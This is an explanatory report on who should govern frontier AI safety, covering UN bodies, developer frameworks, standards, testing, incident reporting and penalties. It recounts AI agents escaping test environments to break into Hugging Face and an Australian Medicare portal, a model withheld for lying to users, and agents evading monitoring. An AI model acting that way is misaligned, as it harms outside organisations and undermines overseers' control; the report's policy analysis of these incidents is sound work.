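# Who should set safety rules for frontier AI: the United Nations, the developers, or others

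## Frontier developers, the United Nations and the kinds of rules at stake

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known; others include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and companies in China. Each new generation of models displaces the last from the frontier. Legislators need a fixed threshold, so they have based it on how much computation a developer uses for training. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵.

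As of December 2026, frontier developers write most of the safety rules for their own models. They choose which dangers to test for and how bad a result must be to stop a release, and mostly decide which outsiders can examine the models. The United Nations, with 193 member states, has two young AI bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for states and others. Neither can test a model or compel a developer to act. Accascina (2026), in the opinion piece *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, complains that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, quotes Nighat Dad, a former member of the Panel, who thinks only a few AI companies and their host governments hold "the brakes".

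### Why one country's model is another country's problem

An AI agent is a system that carries out a chain of actions on a computer with little or no supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that a second firm, Modal, knew of attempts against users of its platforms. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had accessed the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorization. The Australian prime minister disclosed this only on 23 September, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Fladgate.

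Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that all of this happened during testing, before the systems reached any customer. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The timing also meant that Australians were exposed to risk from an experiment their government had no say in.

Neither case did the kind of harm that worries people most, and an Australian review found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data. The cases are stronger evidence that a model can reach across borders than of how bad the results could get. The graver dangers are still forecasts. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, named three of them to the UN Security Council in September: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger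 governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he added that individual countries cannot contain them. Misuse is the easiest example to follow. If somebody used a model to design a pathogen, the epidemic would not stop at the border of the developer's country. And once a developer publishes or loses a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), it cannot recall the copies.

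### Six tasks that go by one name

"Governing AI safety" covers at least six jobs, and people who disagree about who should do it often have different jobs in mind. One danger, an AI agent that escapes onto the internet during a test, is enough to show how these jobs differ.

A norm is an agreement on how developers should behave, for instance that nobody should run a capable agent where it can get into strangers' computers. It is a judgment about acceptable risk and need not mention any technique. A technical standard turns the norm into a specification precise enough to check. It might list the network connections a developer must block, specify the log an agent must produce, and require that an operator be able to stop the agent within a set number of seconds.

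Testing, or evaluation, measures what a model does. For example, a tester puts an AI agent in a closed environment, gives it a reason to leave, and counts how often it gets out. Auditing checks whether the developer ran the tests it claims to have run, on the version it deployed, and whether it acted on the results, so a company can pass a test and still fail an audit. This distinction matters because the companies that build frontier models also design most of the methods for evaluating them, according to the summary of the Scientific Panel's preliminary report in Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* (2026). Governments then depend on what those companies choose to disclose.

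Incident reporting means that after something goes wrong, the developer tells the victims, the authorities and perhaps its competitors. In July, Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in first, and OpenAI revealed afterwards that the agent was its own. Reports are comparable only if everyone counts the same things, so Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident as well as a shared reporting mechanism. Finally, penalizing means punishing a developer that breaks a rule, for example by fining it or ordering it to withdraw a model.

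One organization seldom has all the skills and powers these jobs require. Engineers on a standards committee can specify what evidence an agent must leave, but Biometric Update notes that governments must still decide who has to comply, who inspects and what happens after a failure. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made a similar distinction at the General Assembly in September. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, for technical standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, for verification. A proposal to put the UN or the companies in charge therefore needs to specify which of the six jobs they would do.

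### What force each instrument has

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. They bind states only on the UN's own budget and internal affairs, and they do not bind companies. The Assembly uses them to record how widely states agree and to create UN bodies such as the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, a count it attributes to the UN, while *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), from the Russian trade outlet CNews, reports 42. The draft, which the full Assembly may adopt in December, would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI but would not require any laboratory to change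 what it does.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He cannot legislate, so it is up to the states whether to develop one.

All UN member states agree under the UN Charter to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, its fifteen-member organ for peace and security, and the Council can back those decisions with sanctions. In 2004 it used this power to make general law when it adopted Resolution 1540, which required every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A similar resolution could in principle require every state to inspect its frontier developers.

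A binding Security Council decision needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. CNews reported that when the Council discussed AI on 23 September, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI development, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies, so the Council seems unable to adopt a binding decision about them while the United States holds that view.

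A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and it reaches companies only through the national laws those states then pass. Accascina's model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. Balakrishnan has proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention usually sets general duties first and leaves specific numerical limits to later agreements, so states could sign one fairly soon and still have most of their disagreements to settle. Biometric Update lists two of the unresolved questions: whether one country would recognize an evaluation done in another, and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers.

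National law (in Europe, also EU law) is the instrument that reaches a developer directly. A government can fine a company, order it to act or shut it out of a market, and it can do so quickly and without a new statute. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary sent Anthropic an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. No pledge or UN resolution has had a comparable effect. The episode also shows the limit of national law as a source of shared rules, because one government made a decision that affected users everywhere.

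California and the EU impose binding duties on frontier developers, while the US federal process under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all". In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only with the developer's consent. Anthropic decided in September not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model.

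A contract among companies is also law, but only for its parties. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to probe each other's commercially available models for weaknesses, according to Fladgate. If one company broke it, the other could sue, but an injured third party ordinarily could not, and the two companies could change the terms whenever both agreed. Competition law limits such agreements, because rivals who agree to slow down or hold back products may be running a cartel. A self-regulatory organization, through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its members, also rests on contract unless a statute makes membership compulsory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring one modelled on the US body that oversees brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

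Public pledges, or voluntary commitments, are at the weak end of the range. One is the White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and said they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Another is the Paris Call of November, whose company signatories promised to permit some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone would enforce these promises.

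Governments also make pledges, and the wording can mislead. In the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched in September, Finland and Norway ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). But the call makes nothing mandatory, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no testing regime and specifies no thresholds.

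Pledges still have some force. A company that publicly breaks one damages its reputation, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition regulator, has treated broken privacy promises as deception. Pledges can also become binding when a standards body borrows their wording and a legislature then writes the standard into law.

### From 2023 to December 2026

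The UN's steps up to the summer of 2026 follow Stokel-Walker's account.

- 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the first company forum on frontier safety, and Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI.
- 2024: the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a commitment to closer cooperation on digital technology.
- August 2025: the General Assembly established the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
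- July 2026: delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- September 2026: OpenAI confirmed the work on a standards body (15th), Finland and Norway launched their call (21st), the Security Council met on AI (23rd), and six companies signed the White House accord (29th).
- 9 November 2026: six governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris Call.
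- Late November 2026: Guterres set out his one-year goal at a summit in Barbados, and the Second Committee voted on the Russian draft.
- 3–4 December 2026: the White House announced dates for carrying out its accord, and King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes as industry-backed and not designed to shape future regulation.

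### Four positions on who should set the norms

Some people involved hold more than one of these views. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Security Council for common international standards eight days after his company confirmed it was helping to build a private standards body.

- Guterres and Singapore's government want the norms to come through the United Nations, where every country that bears the risk has a seat.
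- Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to set standards themselves, through a body that, on the report in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, would start without government oversight.
- France, with its Paris Call, and Britain, which wants to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", would have those states and companies that are ready to act go ahead together.
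- The US administration rejects global governance and would leave the rules to national governments, which have the power to punish a developer.

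## Who does which safety task today

Each of the four positions would change the current division of labour. Developers do most of the safety work on frontier models. Governments do some, often only with a developer's permission, and parts of several tasks are left undone.

### Danger thresholds and release decisions

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has promised to add protections or hold a model back. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in a document called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without help, build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every degree of severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise a new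 kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model the company placed at this level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. In further tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened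 operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

Despite the Critical status, OpenAI could release Astra if it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It decided that they did, again mostly on its own tests. In a test of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the systems around it instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI then chose to give the advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first, with wider access to follow for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

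All of these judgments may have been sound. The Critical finding delayed OpenAI's own product, so it does not seem self-serving. But no outsider had a vote on any of them, and some left a lot of room for interpretation. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while the expert-led examples that OpenAI described on 1 September involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI read this evidence cautiously, but a developer under more competitive pressure could have decided that the same results fell just short of the threshold. It could also have changed the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework.

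Developers also decide whether to withhold a model. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved adept at lying to users in tests. Fladgate reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a standard OpenAI had set itself. Anthropic also controls access to its models. It sells one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and it vets the people and organizations that get direct access to Mythos. A government can still intervene after a release, as the US did with its export-control directive in June, but no American or British agency would have had to approve Astra beforehand.

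### Testing before release

Developers run most tests on their own models. The main public bodies that test advanced models are the AI safety institutes, which are government offices. Their network, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", and the members described the science of measurement as their shared focus.

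Three joint tests show what the members do together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics problems, reading-comprehension questions and a multilingual exam. The teams wanted to find out how far their methods differed, and the exercise did not measure any danger. According to Singapore AISI, they met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long an answer could be. Such small choices can change a score, so two governments can test the same model and disagree about it only because their methods differ.

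The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant. The third, which the network published in July 2025, was closer to the incidents of 2026. It tested AI agents on cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part.

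A year later the network produced a best-practice document for third-party evaluators, testers who work for neither the developer nor the customer. In that document, NAAIMES (2026) argues that businesses and governments outside the network will also need such evaluators. Signatories of the Paris Call of November agreed to build a common evaluation framework on the network's work and to collect the non-sensitive results in a public repository, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

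Institutes that share testing methods still need access to the models. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1, so the institutes could run it without asking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so an institute can test those models before release only if the developer agrees. Britain's AI Security Institute had received such access for about two years, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute early access, and the institute could not demand it. Anthropic had given similar US organizations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times. British officials feared that American laboratories were turning protectionist. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received a model from Anthropic in the same period, but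 it was the older Mythos 5, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Australia's government gave its AI safety institute A$30 million to monitor harms and advise on regulation, but no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

Even the institutes that have early access get it only shortly before release, which is too late to prevent escapes like those at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. No institute in the network has a general right to inspect a model while its developer is still training it.

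### Technical standards

Most international technical standards for AI come from two private federations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as the British Standards Institution or Standards Australia. The two federations run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. The national bodies send delegations made up mostly of volunteers whose employers pay for their time. Many work for technology companies and consultancies, and others are academics or civil servants. Consumer and civil society groups can take part but seldom have the money to do so regularly. Each participating country has one vote, so China's vote counts as much as America's, and neither country has a veto.

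A standard starts as a proposal, which a committee has to accept. A working group of experts drafts the text, and the committee comments on it and revises it, often more than once. The draft international standard then goes to all national bodies for a vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO says the process usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

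That is slow compared with the pace of model development. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, in February 2026, and declared Astra Critical less than seven months later. If a committee had begun work on a standard for High models the day the first one was deployed, it would publish the standard in early 2029 on ISO's usual schedule. The process is slow partly because it requires consensus, and the delay matters less for a standard that describes how an organization should manage risk than for one that names particular tests.

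ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the kind of standard that goes out of date more slowly. It specifies how an organization should set up a management system for AI, as ISO 9001 does for quality. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organization must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and societies, decide which controls to apply, and justify leaving out any control listed in the standard's annex. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside certifier can check all this and issue a certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

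ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the hardest choices to the frontier developer. It contains no threshold for dangerous capabilities, no list of tests a model must pass, and no level of risk at which a release must stop. The company writes its own risk criteria and decides which parts of its business the management system covers, so a certificate for a commercial service may not cover the computers on which researchers train new agents. One control in the annex is a plan for telling users about incidents, but the Australian agency that OpenAI's agent broke into was not a user. A developer could follow the standard faithfully and make any of the choices OpenAI made about Astra, or the opposite ones. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires it.

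The ITU is a UN agency whose members are states, but companies and universities can also join and do much of the drafting in its study groups. Its standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary until a state writes them into law. A fast procedure can approve a finished text in about two months. Texts with regulatory implications take a slower route, on which governments have the final say and a single government's objection can stop approval. The ITU is strongest in networks and communications, including common video formats, and has no laboratory for measuring what a frontier model can do. Stokel-Walker reports that its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, argues that standards can translate broad safety commitments into practical requirements. He also describes a new ITU commission on AI whose more than 40 founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so developers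 already have a place inside the UN's technical agency.

Europe's standards bodies have the closest link to law. CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies and have a joint AI committee. ETSI, the third European body, specializes in telecommunications and lets companies join directly. The European Commission can ask these bodies for a standard to support an EU law. If the Commission accepts the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. The industry volunteers who help write these standards therefore have considerable influence over what a law means in practice.

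In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, due by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, partly because they could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which starts from the risks to an organization's own objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with people's health, safety and rights. The request covered "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not frontier models. For frontier models, the EU relies on a separate code of practice, and developers still set the thresholds.

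### Information about threats and flaws

Developers discover problems that others need to know about, such as a new jailbreak or a flaw in a widely used program. They share some of this information with each other, for example in the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

By an older custom, anyone who finds a flaw in someone else's software tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing. Many organizations keep a public inbox for such reports. OpenAI reported that it was following this custom with the two previously unknown flaws Astra had found in the V8 test.

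The custom developed among human researchers, and AI is straining it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, claimed that the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If his figures are even roughly right, checking an inbox once a day is too slow. Nobody is responsible for making sure that a warning shared among American developers also reaches a hospital or ministry in another country.

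### Reporting incidents: the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. It reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. The agent then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, run by the government agency Services Australia, and found a way to run its own instructions on the server through the public interface, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

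At this point nobody could have demanded a notice, because neither the government's systems nor OpenAI had detected the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed with Australian parliamentarians that the breach might never have come to light without the company's own email. OpenAI also learned of the Hugging Face attack a week late, according to Fortune (2026). A duty to report works only once somebody knows there is something to report, so a duty to monitor agents in training would have been more useful during these first weeks.

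OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after finding it in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September. Australia could not have required notice during those four weeks, because its existing duties fall on the organization that suffers an attack, and OpenAI's agent had carried this one out. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions a new rule that firms must disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. The 72-hour rule in the country's Cyber Security Act is narrower and concerns ransomware payments, as Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* explains. Services Australia's own data breach plans, quoted in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, acknowledge that the agency cannot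 compel outside companies to share information, even when a breach exposes Medicare numbers.

The US has no general rule requiring companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. California and the EU do require frontier developers to report some serious incidents, but to their own authorities. This breach probably would not have qualified anyway, because both definitions concentrate on grave harms such as death or serious injury. No UN body receives incident reports from developers. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when to disclose the breach. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first and had been trying to work out what standard to apply. In early September Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman,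 who did not mention the breach and, according to Kwon, had not heard of it.

OpenAI emailed its notice to the Services Australia inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, at 2.42 in the morning Australian time, and described a "security vulnerability". In effect, the company reported its own break-in through the customary process for reporting flaws. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that staff had seen a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. No rule specified whom OpenAI should notify, and the government had no arrangement for passing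 such a message upwards. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

Marles called the impact "relatively minor", but the timing makes the case useful. The email came 84 days after the breach: 55 days passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach, and 29 afterwards. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by about 26 days, or somewhat more if OpenAI found the breach before 12 August, but it would not have made OpenAI discover the breach sooner. Governments are not always quicker. The same audit that iTnews describes found that Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator over seven years, and that 71% were reported 50 or more days after the agency learned of them.

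OpenAI has since changed its practice voluntarily. It told New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours, and by October it had notified more than 100 organizations around the world of incidents involving its agents. But it disclosed only the cases it thought others should hear about. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of events in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds, including by escaping or evading monitoring. Many of these events may not have affected anyone outside the companies. Because there is no agreed definition of an incident, the developer decides which events count.

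Both companies told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the case. The recommendation on reporting was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), but Albanese promised that reporting would be mandatory. The bill is due in 2027, and the deadline for reports is still undecided. Even then, the duty would protect only Australians. The Paris Call's signatories promised to strengthen early warning and to study a dedicated international mechanism, but for now a country whose systems an agent enters still depends on the developer to report it voluntarily.

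### Auditing

Developers do much of their own safety auditing. OpenAI has been searching about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaving agents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors and spending more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic went through hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no breach of a government system there.

Outsiders can verify some of these statements better than others. Australia owns the Medicare server, so its forensic investigators could look for traces of what the agent had opened. They can't similarly check how many other organizations OpenAI's agents entered, because that evidence is in OpenAI's logs. An independent auditor would need access to those logs and, at this scale, probably use of the company's computers.

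No public body audits every frontier developer. Private firms audit developers against ISO/IEC 42001, but these audits cover the management system, not whether a particular model is safe. The White House accord includes a promise of external auditors, but in early December it was still unclear what they would be free to examine or publish.

### Penalties

A government (or the EU) can punish a developer only if the developer has broken a law. HeadTopics, which reposts Australian press coverage, reports that OpenAI's agent broke no current Australian law, but the federal police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI is not expected to face any legal consequence. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, objected that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". Prosecution would be difficult because criminal law usually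 requires intent by a person, and the company maintains that nobody intended the break-in.

To close this gap, Australia plans an AI safety regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose what Albanese called "significant penalties", according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm, under which prosecutors might not have to prove intent. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties. This is sensible because OpenAI was the only source of the news in June's case, and a company that expects a fine for every breach it reports has a reason to look less hard for them.

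In the meantime, a government can put pressure on AI companies in other ways, such as through data centre approvals. When the Medicare story broke, Australia had yet to clear large data centres whose main customers would be OpenAI and Anthropic, and TimesLIVE reported that the affair might affect such decisions. But this leverage depends on having something the companies want, and many countries that an AI agent could reach from California have no data centre projects to block.

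The table lists the seven tasks as they stood in early December 2026.

| Task | Who does it | On what authority | What nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting danger thresholds and deciding on release | Each developer, for its own models | Its own framework, which it can rewrite | Approve every frontier release from outside |
| Testing before release | Developers; safety institutes where developers let them in | The developer's consent; the institutes' government mandates | Test all frontier models, or inspect them routinely during training |
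| Writing technical standards | ISO/IEC, the ITU, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI | Votes of their members; binding only if a law or contract adds force | Set a common limit on how dangerous a released model may be |
| Sharing threat and vulnerability information | Developers, with one another and with software maintainers | Custom and private agreements | Make sure that warnings reach every country at risk |
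| Reporting incidents | The developer whose model caused the incident | Mostly its own discretion; some duties in California and the EU | Guarantee that a victim abroad is told |
| Auditing | Developers' own reviewers; private certifiers for management systems | Company policy and contracts | Check every developer's safety claims against its internal records |
| Penalizing | National governments and the EU | Their own laws | Punish a developer on behalf of all the countries it affects |

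## The case for the United Nations setting the norms

Several safety jobs that nobody does today, such as guaranteeing that a victim abroad is told about a break-in, would mainly protect people who live far from any frontier developer. The argument for having the United Nations set the norms starts with these people.

### A say for everyone who bears the risk

Setting a norm for frontier AI means judging how much risk is acceptable, and the UN's supporters hold that everyone who bears the risk should have a say. António Guterres relied on this idea at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November 2026. According to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026), he conceded that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are poorly equipped for a world in which power moves from states to "a small number of companies and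 persons". But he insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world.

His co-host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, complained that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them. When asked, she agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. Such a switch would let Barbados drop a model its banks and ministries had bought, but it would not have helped Australia in June, because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one that OpenAI had not sold to anyone. Liability would cover such a case, but a small country would have trouble collecting from a Californian company without the cooperation of the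 United States. Large markets can bargain with developers over access, so small states have more to gain from rules that apply everywhere.

They are also less able to protect themselves. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, argues that models may come from a couple of places but their risks can travel anywhere. He cites World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Australia is a high-income country, and its agency still took almost 36 hours to find OpenAI's email.

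Guterres also warned the summit of a race to the bottom on safety standards, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. If one government demands strict tests before release and another doesn't, developers may prefer the second. Each government then has a reason to be lenient, even if all of them would rather be strict. A common minimum would remove that reason if the countries where frontier developers work adopted it. For now these are mostly the United States and China, so a norm supported by 190 countries could still fail to stop the race if those two stayed out.

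Finally, the UN has no model to sell, whereas OpenAI was judging its own product when it assessed whether Astra had crossed its danger threshold. This is a good reason to trust UN officials and scientists more than a company to decide what risk is acceptable, but a weaker reason to trust the UN's member states, some of which want their national companies to win. Supporters can answer that no single country's commercial interest would dominate among 193 members, whereas one country's could in a club of AI powers.

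### What states have authorized so far

The UN's present AI bodies grew out of the High-level Advisory Body on AI that Guterres convened in 2023. Its 39 experts published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for AI standards, a network and a fund to help poorer countries build AI skills, a framework for the data used in training, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did not propose an agency with inspectors, but they thought states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

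Member states adopted the first two ideas that same month in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty. It also asked the Secretary-General to work out how to pay for AI capacity-building, and that request led to the fund Guterres now proposes.

The details followed on 26 August 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The resolution created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

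The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. He must consider expertise, range of disciplines, gender and geography, and can recommend no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that Guterres chose the first Panel from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. It also reported an American complaint that the process was not transparent. The members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and Iranian, Israeli and Russian scientists serve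 together.

The Panel's mandate is narrow. It produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", and can add thematic briefs. It synthesizes existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to examine a model or see a company's records. It could therefore report how often agents escape from test environments, if someone had published the figures, but it could not tell governments to ban such tests.

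The Global Dialogue brings governments, companies, academics and civil society together for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. It can't adopt rules. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion. The resolution comes closest to norm-setting in its plans for the second Dialogue, in May 2027, when the co-chairs must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance".

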